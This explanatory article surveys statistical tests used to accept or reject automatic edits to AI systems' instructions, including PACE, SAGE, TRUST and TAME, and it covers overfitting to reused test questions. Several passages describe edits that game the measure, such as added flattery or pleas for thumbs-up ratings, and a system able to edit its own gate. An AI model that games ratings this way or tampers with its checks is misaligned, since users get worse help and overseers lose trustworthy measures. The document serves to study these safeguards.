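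In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two sets of opinion data that included known spammers, mostly careless or dishonest paid workers. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The filters did the least damage when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, even though spammers made up 15% of raters in one dataset and 19% in the other.

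If the team knows which group each rater belongs to, it can better separate a minority's real disagreement from careless rating. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that sometimes disagreed with the rest. Standard methods lost more of the minority's views as the disagreements became more common. A model that estimated a separate answer for each group recovered most of those views and could still identify careless raters. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority raters to distinguish real disagreement from spam.

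Few products ask users whether they are blind. A team could infer groups from how people rate, but accounts planted by a competitor also agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, so this method might protect those accounts as a minority. The team may not be able to tell 50 blind customers from 50 fake ones by their ratings alone, but it would hear the problem if it opened a few of the conversations with a screen reader.

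## How can a test tell a better edit from a lucky one?

Even when every rating is honest, an edit can look better than it is because its raters happened to be in a good mood or ask easy questions. Suppose a company rewords its support assistant's greeting in a way that makes no difference to anyone, then compares the last 30 ratings of the old version with the first 30 of the new one. The two averages will rarely be identical, so the new version will come out ahead, and a greedy gate will accept it, nearly half the time.

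Harmful edits can also pass the test. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the difference between two averages of 30 ratings each has a standard error of about 0.26 stars. An edit that makes the assistant 0.1 stars worse will then get a higher average rating than the current version about a third of the time.

When the useless greeting passes the gate, it wins by about 0.2 stars on average, so the company's log shows a gain that isn't real. Picking the best of several candidates also inflates scores, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. If ten equally good candidates each get 30 ratings, the top one will score about 0.28 stars above its true average.

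Greedy gates are still in use. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft and three Chinese universities that edits a document of instructions for an AI model and accepts any edit that raises the model's score on a set of validation questions. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), which follows SkillOpt's procedure for dividing up the data, lists only 18 validation questions for one mathematics benchmark. With so few, one lucky answer looks like a gain of 5.6 percentage points and is enough to get an edit accepted.

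SkillOpt still raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on separate test questions from 58.8% to 82.3% across six benchmarks, with between one and four accepted edits on each. Almost any gate will keep an edit that helps that much, but a careful test matters when effects are small compared with the noise, as they usually are with ratings.

### Testing the ratings before and after an edit

Costa's gate tries to screen out luck by requiring more than a 0.05-star gain between the two windows of ratings. The rise must also pass a one-sided Welch t-test at the 5% level, which divides it by its standard error:

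t = (new average − old average) ÷ √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where n is the number of ratings in each window, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings. In large windows, t has to reach about 1.645. A useless edit gets that far by luck 5% of the time.

(If the ratings don't look normally distributed, Costa switches to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. This would probably happen often, because star ratings take only five values and tend to pile up at the top.)

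The rule determines how many ratings the gate needs. The figures below are calculated from the rule, assuming a standard deviation of one star, and aren't results from Costa's study.

| Ratings in each window | Smallest observed gain the gate accepts | Chance of accepting a true gain of 0.05 stars | Chance of accepting a true gain of 0.2 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.43 stars | 7% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.23 stars | 10% | 41% |
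| 400 | 0.12 stars | 17% | 88% |
| 2,165 | 0.05 stars | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 4,950 | 0.05 stars | 50% | nearly 100% |

With 30 ratings in each window, an observed gain must reach about 0.43 stars to be significant, so the 0.05-star requirement has no effect. It has an effect only when each window has more than about 2,165 ratings.

The number of ratings the t-test needs to detect a true gain of 0.05 stars 80% of the time is

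n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 4,950 in each window,

where 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80%. Even then, Costa's gate would accept only half of such edits. A true gain of exactly 0.05 stars shows up as less than 0.05 half the time, and the gate rejects it when it does. Anyone who wants to keep gains of this size has to set the required gain lower.

Costa's 300 sessions are far fewer than this requires. The published algorithm tests one candidate at a time, so testing all 80 updates would take about 2,400 rated sessions with windows of 30 ratings, and nearly 400,000 with windows of 4,950. If each window held only four ratings, an update would need an observed gain of about 1.4 stars to pass. The test is therefore very unlikely to have approved most of the updates.

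Retesting an edit after an automatic repair weakens the test further. If neither the original nor the repaired version helps, the chance that one of them passes is close to 10% instead of 5%.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A statistically significant rise in ratings doesn't show that the edit caused it. Suppose an edit to a tax-filing assistant goes live the day after the filing deadline. The earlier ratings come from people panicking about the deadline, and the later ones from people checking on a refund. The average rises by half a star, and with a few hundred ratings the t-test gives a tiny p-value. The difference in ratings is real, but it arose because the deadline had passed.

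The timing of an edit can make it look better than it is, even when nothing outside changes. Builders and proposers tend to make changes after a run of bad ratings. Part of any bad run is bad luck, so ratings in the next window will probably be higher whatever the edit does. In Costa's study, the person using the assistant was also getting more practised with it every week.

Random assignment deals with these problems. During the trial, software randomly assigns each user to the incumbent or the candidate, and both versions collect ratings over the same days, so the tax deadline affects both groups equally. The company needs to assign users rather than single messages, because someone who gets a bad answer from one version may let that annoyance affect their ratings of the other.

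Random assignment doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed. Han and colleagues measured a 9.7% increase in hearts, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034) even with a million prompts for each version. Detecting an increase of that size 80% of the time, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, would take about 1.4 million messages for each version.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

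A team needs far less data if both versions answer the same questions, because neither version can then draw a harder set. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose each version gets 60% of the questions right, and on 10% of the questions one version is right and the other is wrong. Testing both on the same set then takes only about a fifth as many questions as testing them on separate sets, for the same precision.

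Counting only the cases where the candidate and the incumbent disagree also makes the test resemble tossing a coin. A case is a win if the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong, and a loss if the reverse is true. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement is no more likely to be a win than a loss. The gate checks whether there are more wins than a fair coin would plausibly produce.

### Testing by betting

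An ordinary test works only if the team decides in advance how many results to collect and then looks once. People rarely wait, and constant checking would let an automatic loop accept a good edit sooner and waste less on a bad one. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) illustrates the danger with a trial in which both groups get the same version. The result still becomes "significant" at some point if someone keeps watching it. With a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

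ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, an independent researcher's proposal for self-improving agents, replaces this kind of test with a betting game. The gate starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each disagreement between the two versions, it bets half its current wealth that the candidate will win:

- after a win, E becomes E × (1 + 0.5);
- after a loss, E becomes E × (1 − 0.5).

The wealth, E, is an e-value, which measures the evidence that the candidate is better. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

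Seven straight wins bring E to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight wins to pass. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with two losses it needs eleven.

Stopping early is safe because nobody can expect to make money from a fair game. If wins and losses are equally likely, E is as likely to grow by half as to shrink by half, so on average it stays the same. If 1,000 useless candidates each start with £1 and stop playing on reaching £20, their expected total remains £1,000 however long they play. That is enough for an average of at most 50 of them, or 5%, to ever reach £20. This limit holds however often the results are checked, so the gate can check after every question. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

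The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a system that tests hundreds of edits can still accept many bad ones. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a similar gate with a fixed error budget.

### What PACE kept and what it missed

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, solving primary-school maths problems from GSM8K. Another language model proposed edits to the models' instructions. The gate used the same 40 questions throughout each run. ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on a set of 120 questions that the gate never used, and counted an acceptance as false if accuracy on those questions stayed the same or fell.

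In the first experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it produced a large gain. The second experiment had no planted gain, and the models answered with some randomness, as they do in most products. The results are averages over five runs of the first experiment and three of the second.

| Experiment and model | Gate | Edits accepted per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy |
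|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| No planted gain, 0.5B | PACE | 0.3 | too few to judge | 0 points |
| No planted gain, 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
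| No planted gain, 1.5B | PACE | 0.3 | too few to judge | −1 point |
| No planted gain, 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points |
| No planted gain, 3B | PACE | 0 | none accepted | 0 points |

The difference in the number of accepted edits is large and consistent, but the differences in accuracy are less certain. With a planted gain on the 3B model, the greedy gate's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points) that ZayxShawn doesn't claim the 20-point gap is real. Many of the false acceptances also didn't hurt accuracy. On the 3B model with no planted gain, the greedy gate accepted 13 edits per run and accuracy ended where it began. Still, each needless edit makes the instructions longer or harder for a person to check.

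Using a statistical test seems to matter more than basing that test on betting. In the planted-gain experiment, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions, like PACE, accepted one edit per run, with no false acceptances and nearly the same accuracy. PACE's advantage was that it could stop early. It used about 18% fewer question evaluations than the greedy gate, and nobody had to choose how many questions to use for each decision.

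The drawback is that PACE misses small improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, with about 18 points to gain from removing it, the greedy gate gained all 18 and PACE gained 14. This is probably because a gain of 18 points on 40 questions is about seven more wins than losses, just short of the eight straight wins PACE requires. A gain of 5 points is only two questions, so PACE would almost always reject it.

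ZayxShawn suggests using more questions or a lower threshold when small gains matter. More questions may not be enough, because the gate bets half its wealth on each disagreement, so one win followed by one loss leaves it with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it had. E grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is better, but its E will tend to shrink however long the trial lasts. If the gate bets a fifth of its wealth instead, E grows for this candidate and reaches 20 after about 150 disagreements on average.

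### Counting what an edit breaks

An edit can raise the total score while breaking things that used to work. A spreadsheet assistant might get better at dates but start getting currency wrong, which would leave customers who only work with currency worse off even if the average improved. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replaced SkillOpt's greedy gate with one that counts these failures, which they call regressions.

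SAGE runs both versions on the same validation questions and counts w wins and ℓ regressions. In its simplest form, it then applies an exact binomial test:

p = the chance of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses of a fair coin.

The formula printed in the paper gives the chance of *more* than w heads, rather than at least w. But the paper also notes that p is 1 when the versions never disagree, which is true only for "at least". Used as printed, the formula would give p = 0 to an edit with one win and no regressions, so the test would accept the edit because of a single lucky answer.

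| Wins | Regressions | Net gain | p | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.11 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.06 | No |

A greedy gate would accept all five of these edits. It would also treat 8–0 and 20–12 as equally good, since both add eight correct answers. Wang and colleagues compare 8–0 with 5–3 to argue that the mix of wins and losses matters. Chance alone would rarely make all eight disagreements go one way, but it often produces a 5–3 split.

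SAGE's test needs only five wins with no losses, whereas PACE needs eight. PACE needs more because it can stop at any time, while SAGE's result is checked only once, after all the questions. If PACE bet everything each time, it would also need only five wins, but a single loss would leave it with nothing left to bet.

SAGE can also treat a regression as worse than a missed improvement. A weight λ sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression, and the test replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads λ/(1 + λ) of the time. If λ is 2, the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, so an 8–0 record still passes (p = 0.04), but 11–1 narrowly fails (p = 0.054), although it would pass easily with a fair coin. A further rule rejects any edit that breaks more than a set fraction of the questions the incumbent solved.

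### How SAGE performed

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's original gate using four models (DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) and five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, spreadsheets, two kinds of question answering, and simulated household tasks. Both gates received the same number of proposed edits from the same proposer.

The share of previously solved questions broken by accepted edits fell in 19 of the 20 combinations and stayed the same in the other. With DeepSeek, it fell from 36.5% to zero in mathematics and from 42.8% to zero on questions about office documents. On the SearchQA trivia questions, where the greedy gate did little damage, the share fell only from 4.8% to 3.7%.

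Final scores were higher with SAGE than with SkillOpt in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Most of the gain came from comparing the two versions question by question, which added 6.2 points without the significance test. The test added another 2.5. If a team can make only one improvement to a greedy gate, these results favor recording which questions each edit breaks.

At each step, SAGE accepts only edits that the greedy gate would also accept. Its higher scores must therefore come from the edits it rejected and from the later edits the proposer could make to undamaged instructions.

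Wang and colleagues don't state how many validation questions they used. If they had 18 in mathematics, as in *GraphSkillEvo*, an edit would have to fix at least five without breaking any to pass, a gain of 28 percentage points. Such a gate would work well while big mistakes remained, but once those were fixed it would accept almost no edits.

### From right answers to ratings

Both ZayxShawn and Wang and colleagues tested their gates only on tasks with checkable answers, not on ratings from people. Two versions of a system can attempt the same maths problem, and every attempt can be marked right or wrong. But a customer normally talks to only one version and usually leaves without rating it, and any rating they do give is an opinion that can't be checked against an answer key.

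A product can recover the paired comparison by sometimes showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Each choice is a win or a loss, and ZayxShawn notes that PACE can use such preferences. But users will tolerate this only occasionally, and it compares single answers, whereas many edits affect the whole conversation.

Another option is to have a language model choose between the versions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, built a gate in which a model picks the better answer on each of three examples, and the candidate is accepted if it wins at least as many as the incumbent. If the two versions are equally good and the model's choices are effectively coin tosses, the candidate is accepted half the time, so this gate filters out luck no better than a greedy one.

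Their results were mixed when the judge replaced scored answers altogether. With the small model Qwen3-8B, accuracy on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, was 60% with the judge and 50% with the usual scoring. On HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, it was 59.3% with the judge and 77.0% with the usual scoring. Asking the judge about more examples and feeding its choices into PACE would address the problem of luck, but not the judge's preference for polished writing, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

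### Tests for users who see only one version

When each user sees only one version, a gate can still use a betting test by pairing ratings from different users. It assigns users at random to the candidate or the incumbent, then compares the next rating from each group. A thumbs-up for the candidate and a thumbs-down for the incumbent counts as a win, and the reverse counts as a loss. If the two groups are equally likely to approve, wins and losses are equally likely, so the 5% guarantee still holds. But the comparison is less precise than one in which both versions answer the same questions, because the paired users asked different ones.

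Suppose an edit raises approval from 70% to 75%. The candidate wins 22.5% of the pairs (0.75 × 0.30) and loses 17.5% (0.25 × 0.70), so it wins 56% of the pairs where the two versions differ. That is below the 63% that PACE's usual bet requires, so the gate would accept this edit at most about one time in five, however many ratings came in. With a bet of an eighth, E would reach 20 after about 960 pairs on average, or roughly 1,900 ratings. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as the Google programmers did, testing this one edit would take about 320,000 answers.

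Statisticians have built better tools for this case. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) constructs e-values for comparing separate groups, which suits thumbs-up rates, and reports that they need sample sizes competitive with those of ordinary tests. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes a related method already in use at Adobe, whose testing service gives customers a confidence interval for the difference between two versions that stays valid however often they check it. Costa says a sequential test could replace the t-test in the gate.

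Star ratings need more careful analysis than thumbs because they are ordinal. They have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from one star to two is as big as the step from four to five. Suppose an edit leads ten users to raise their rating from four stars to five and five others to lower theirs from three stars to one. The average doesn't change, so a t-test finds no difference, even though twice as many users raised their rating as lowered it.

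Fellows (2017), in *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators*, offers a sequential test that uses only the order of the scores. In effect, it estimates how often a random user of one version gives a higher rating than a random user of the other. *Betting on Bets* (2026) provides an anytime-valid test of a stricter condition called stochastic dominance. For star ratings, this would mean that the candidate gets no more one-star ratings than the current version, no more ratings of two stars or below, and so on. The edit in the example fails because it creates five new one-star ratings. Before choosing a test, the team has to decide whether those five users matter more than the ten happier ones, which depends on what went wrong for the five.

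None of these tests can correct for an edit that changes who leaves a rating. A team can avoid that problem by counting everyone assigned to each version and comparing thumbs-up clicks per user instead of per rating. Han and colleagues did something similar by dividing hearts by all messages. Any difference in clicks per user beyond luck is a real effect of the edit on how often people click, so an edit that ends every answer with a plea for a thumbs-up could still pass.

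## How can mistakes be limited over hundreds of edits?

A test at the 5% level limits the risk of error in a single decision, but a self-improving system may make hundreds of decisions. Suppose a proposer writes 80 edits, as many as Costa's system made, and none of them helps. If a gate tests each edit independently at the 5% level, it accepts four on average (80 × 0.05), and the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. If every rejected edit is repaired and tested again, as in Costa's design, the expected number of accepted edits rises to about eight.

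Edits that don't help are common. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the version they would have replaced, and the average rewrite was worse.

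### Reusing the same test questions

The arithmetic above assumes that each edit is tested on new data. Most automatic loops instead reuse one set of validation questions, and a proposer that sees the scores can gradually fit its edits to those questions.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers. A competitor submits 400 sets of random answers and sees the score of each. About half will score above 50% by luck. If the competitor then answers each question by majority vote among those sets, the combined entry will score about 64%, though it would still score 50% on new questions. A proposer can inflate its score in much the same way by accident if it builds each edit on earlier edits that scored well.

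In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the published scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Under their method, the leaderboard publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The competitor with the random answers would see the same score almost every time and couldn't tell which sets of answers to keep.

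*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related tool for people who have both a training set and a protected set, called a holdout. If the two sets give roughly the same answer to a question, the tool returns the training set's answer. If they disagree, it returns a slightly randomised version of the holdout's answer, which counts towards a fixed limit. Once that limit is reached, the tool stops answering questions.

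Real developers may overfit far less than a deliberate attacker. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the entries to a real competition. But self-improving systems often use much smaller test sets than competitions do, and Hu and Tang found that smaller sets led to much more overfitting. In their preplanned experiments, a greedy gate's final score on 16 reused questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

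The proposer in those experiments never saw the 16 questions, because its examples of failures came from a separate pool. Repeatedly choosing the highest scorer was enough to inflate the score. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, measured how much the inflation grows when the proposer does see the questions. With ten questions in each of six categories, a greedy gate overstated its total gain by 6.8 points when the proposer saw them and by 4.6 when it didn't. Hiding the test questions therefore helps but doesn't make a small set reliable.

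Hu and Tang suggest measuring a system's real improvement by scoring its first and latest versions on questions the gate has never used. In their test, 64 such questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the resources needed to run the loop. This keeps a team from believing a false gain, although the gate can still accept bad edits.

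### No false acceptance in the whole run

The strictest guarantee limits the chance that a system will accept even one edit that doesn't help over its whole lifetime, for example to 5%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers this guarantee by adapting Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove such things about a chatbot, so the paper replaces the proof with a statistical test.

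The method treats the 5% as a budget and spends part of it on each test. One way to do this is to run test number k at the level

0.05 ÷ [k × (k + 1)].

These levels never add up to more than 5%, however many edits the system tests. The table shows how many wins in a row a candidate needs under SAGE's exact paired test, compared with five at the usual 5% level.

| Test number | Level | Wins needed, with no losses |
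|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 12 |
| 80 | 0.0008% | 17 |

Failed tests count too, so retesting a repaired edit uses up another test, and restarting the software must not reset the count. The guarantee also assumes that each test uses new data, or new random draws from a large pool, and that the system can't edit its own gate.

A team that can collect more data can use tests this strict and still detect small gains. Splitting the 5% equally among 80 edits makes the level for each test 80 times stricter, but requires less than three times as many ratings. Detecting a gain of 0.05 stars 80% of the time then takes about 13,200 ratings for each version, compared with 4,950 for a single test at the 5% level.

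If the amount of data is fixed, the gate misses good edits instead. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, their test would detect a modest improvement 29% of the time at the 5% significance level, but only 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test.

They also simulated thousands of runs of 40 proposals each. Ordinary tests at the 5% level accepted at least one edit that didn't help in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, depending on the setting, and the whole-run budget reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But the budget also rejected more good edits, so the final systems were slightly worse. Nearly all the errors it prevented were edits that made no difference, and the ordinary tests almost never accepted a harmful one. The extra protection was therefore not worthwhile in these simulations.

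Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier, where it made only two decisions. It accepted a candidate that was 12 points better and rejected the next one, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but then won 401 comparisons and lost 405. This shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how it would perform over hundreds.

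### Keeping the guarantee when questions are reused

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the whole-run guarantee to a gate that uses the same questions every time. In its method, REUSE, the proposer receives only the gate's decision to accept or reject each edit, never scores or questions from the test set.

With this restriction, the next edit can depend on the test questions only through the earlier accept-or-reject decisions. Ten such decisions can turn out in only 1,024 ways. REUSE divides its error budget among all of these possible outcomes, so its guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

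The number of possible histories grows quickly, and the evidence required grows with it. With eight candidates in each round, a candidate needs about ten straight wins to pass in the first round, and more than 50 in round 100 after three acceptances. REUSE is therefore practical only with a large test set.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that adjusted the settings of a program for predicting forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the gate had 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, a greedy gate accepted 75 edits that didn't help, almost a fifth of its accepted edits, while REUSE accepted none. The final systems improved by nearly the same amount, 7.04 points with the greedy gate and 7.02 with REUSE. A gate that divided its error budget equally among all possible tests also accepted no bad edits, but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE probably gained more than the equal-split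 gate because it uses more of its error budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

### A limited share of bad edits

A team might accept a few bad edits in return for more good ones, but it can't work out how many bad ones to expect from an ordinary test's 5% error rate alone. Suppose 70 of 80 edits are useless, ten are good, and the gate detects half of the good ones. On average, it will accept five good edits and 3.5 useless ones, so about 40% of accepted edits will be useless.

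Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a limit on this share directly. Their method, TRUST, controls what they call the false evolution rate:

false evolution rate = average of (accepted edits that lose at least ε ÷ all accepted edits),

where ε is a loss the team is prepared to tolerate and the average is over all the ways the run could have gone. A run with no accepted edits counts as zero. If a system accepts ten edits and two of them lose more than the tolerance, the share for that run is 20%. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points and limited the rate to 30%.

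TRUST also uses an error budget, but each accepted edit makes the next test easier to pass. If a 30% budget is spread equally over 30 rounds, the first test runs at a 1% level, and each accepted edit raises the level of later tests by one percentage point, so a test after four acceptances runs at 5%. The level can rise because one more bad edit adds less to the share of accepted edits that are bad when the system has accepted more edits. A language model can assign more of the budget to promising edits, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly.

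The evidence takes the form of an e-value, which TRUST corrects for reused questions. It converts the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's scores on a question, D, to a scale from 0 to 1:

Y = (1 + D) ÷ 2.

A candidate that is 10 points worse has an average Y of 0.45, so without reuse the test would look for evidence that the average is higher than that. TRUST raises this bar to

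0.45 + ζ × β,

where ζ is the chance that the next question has already appeared in an earlier round and β is the size of the correction. Gao and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which raises the bar to 0.46 when every question is an old one.

The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough. A candidate that is really 10 points worse must score at least 8 points worse on old questions, on average, whatever has happened in the run so far. How much old questions overstate a candidate's performance depends on what the proposer has learned from them, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate this from the data. In one set of their experiments, with no correction, 23% of accepted edits didn't help, compared with 10% at a correction of 0.01 and none at 0.03. The 0.03 correction also reduced the final gain.

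### How TRUST compared with other gates

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. They ran every combination five times, with 30 rounds per run. The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and benchmark. An edit counts as bad if it did not improve performance on 300 separate test questions.

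| Gate | Gain in test score | Accepted edits that were bad | Good edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, looser version | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, stricter version | 0 points | none accepted | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% |

The drop from 45.59% to 2.78% is large, but PACE, which controls the error of each decision separately, did slightly better on that measure. TRUST, however, accepted more good edits than PACE. Its final score was only about a point higher than the greedy gate's, but it avoided the greedy gate's setbacks, in which the test score fell by an average of 5 points from an earlier peak.

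The Statistical Gödel Machine did so badly partly because it had little data in the experiment. Using all 200 validation questions and the simplest method that Wu and colleagues describe, a candidate would have to lead by about 19 points to pass even the first test, though an exact paired test would require a smaller lead.

The 2.78% result is also much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem allows up to 30% of accepted edits, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't count smaller losses. Five edits that each lost 9 points could take a system from 80% to 35% without any of them counting as false. Regulators of medical software face a similar danger when they approve a series of updates that are each "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon called this "bio-creep" in 2021.

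### Did stricter gates produce better systems?

Preventing false acceptances doesn't necessarily produce a better system. Hu and Tang compared several gates over whole runs that reused the same 16 questions, and none of the alternatives beat the greedy gate. A gate that chose a candidate on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind the greedy gate, which could be chance. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, an ordinary 5% significance test finished 7 points behind with one model and 12 with another.

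Hu and Tang suggest a reason that greedy gates can do better than expected. An incumbent that got its place partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions. Later candidates have to beat that score, so the gate becomes stricter by accident. They call this "lock-in", although they didn't establish how much it contributed.

New data for every test would remove this accidental protection. Hamm and Zhang started with a prompt that was already good, drew new questions for each of 100 decisions, and accepted any edited prompt that scored higher than the current one. In 7 of 10 runs, true average accuracy fell more than 2 points below an earlier level, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain. When they accepted only edits that led by at least one standard error, no run fell that far, and the final gain was almost the same (3.4 points instead of 3.7).

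Live ratings resemble this second case, because each edit gets ratings from new conversations. They are also noisier than test questions, and most edits to a mature product probably have small effects. A gate for ratings therefore needs to require at least a modest margin of improvement, even though stricter gates brought little benefit in several experiments on reused questions.

### Losses that an average hides

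All the guarantees so far concern an average, which can rise while one part of a system gets much worse. Hamm and Zhang's method, TAME, divides tasks into categories and accepts a candidate only if it passes two checks:

- its average score is at least τ higher than the incumbent's;
- its score in every category is no more than η below a reference level, which they call the anchor.

The choice of anchor, the level each candidate is compared with, matters most over a long run. Many gates use the incumbent, including SAGE's limit on broken questions and the gate that Zhang and colleagues used in Self-Harness. But each accepted loss then lowers the standard for the next edit. TAME can instead use the level at the start of the run, which never changes, or the best level reached so far, which can only rise.

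Hamm and Zhang work through an example in which a system has two categories of task, such as refunds and passwords. It starts at 50% on refunds and 10% on passwords, and six good edits raise refunds to 80%. The proposer then suggests 25 more edits. Each lowers refunds by 1.9 points, which is within the tolerance of 2 points in any category, and raises passwords by 3.5, so the average rises by 0.8.

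| Anchor | How many of the 25 edits pass | Refunds at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Starting version | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level so far | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

When the gate compares each edit with the current version, every step is within the tolerance, yet refunds fall by 47.5 points overall. Using the other anchors stops the decline but also reduces the gain in passwords. That tradeoff may not be worthwhile if the two categories matter equally, but it is if the declining category is something like refusing to help with suicide.

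The starting anchor compares each edit with the original system, so no category can fall more than η below its starting score if scores are exact. If scores are estimated, the limit is η plus twice the largest estimation error, however many edits the system accepts. A gate that compares each edit with the current version has no such limit, even if it tolerates no measured loss, because noise can hide a small real loss in each edit and these losses can add up.

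### What happened in the TAME experiments

Hamm and Zhang tested TAME with Qwen3-4B, a small model that edited its own instructions for six categories of maths task. Each run had 50 decisions. They did 15 runs with each of two gates that checked only average accuracy. In 13 of those 30 runs, accuracy in some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level while the average was higher than at the start. In one of these runs, an edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% while geometry accuracy fell from 29% to 8%.

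Later edits had repaired the loss in all 13 cases by the end of the run, so an evaluation of the final version alone would not have detected it. In a live product, though, people with geometry questions would have received the worse version until those later edits.

No category fell that far in the 30 runs that used the starting or best-so-far anchor. But the average gain was smaller, at 37 points with the starting anchor and 34 with the best-so-far anchor, compared with 44 for a greedy gate.

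None of the 15 runs that compared each edit with the incumbent lost a category either, but they accepted only about four edits each, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that such losses add up comes from simulations with 300 decisions, in which improving one category often harmed another. A gate that compared edits with the incumbent lost a category in 20% to 58% of simulated runs, depending on the type of problem, while gates that used either of the two fixed standards did so in 1% or fewer.

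### Applying these guarantees to ratings

None of these methods has been shown to work on live ratings. Their inventors tested them in simulations and on tasks with checkable answers.

Collecting new ratings for every edit would solve the problem of reused questions, because a proposer can't fit its edits to the quirks of people who haven't yet rated anything. But the proposer can still learn what users in general reward. An edit that adds flattery will raise new ratings as reliably as old ones, and it will qualify as a real improvement under all three kinds of guarantee, because they define improvement as a higher score.

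Ratings also change when the system doesn't. Wu and colleagues' guarantee that a system never gets worse depends on the measure and the mix of tasks staying the same, and so does a fixed anchor. If a tax assistant began the year with 4.6 stars from people with simple returns, an edit in April might fail only because the April customers have harder questions. The best-so-far anchor is even less reliable, since one month of unusually high ratings could set a standard that no later edit can meet.

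A team could keep the starting version running for a small random group of users and compare each new version's ratings with that group's current ratings. *Iterate Until Retrieved* similarly hid new memory entries from some users. Over a long period, though, the comparison group would be stuck with an outdated assistant.

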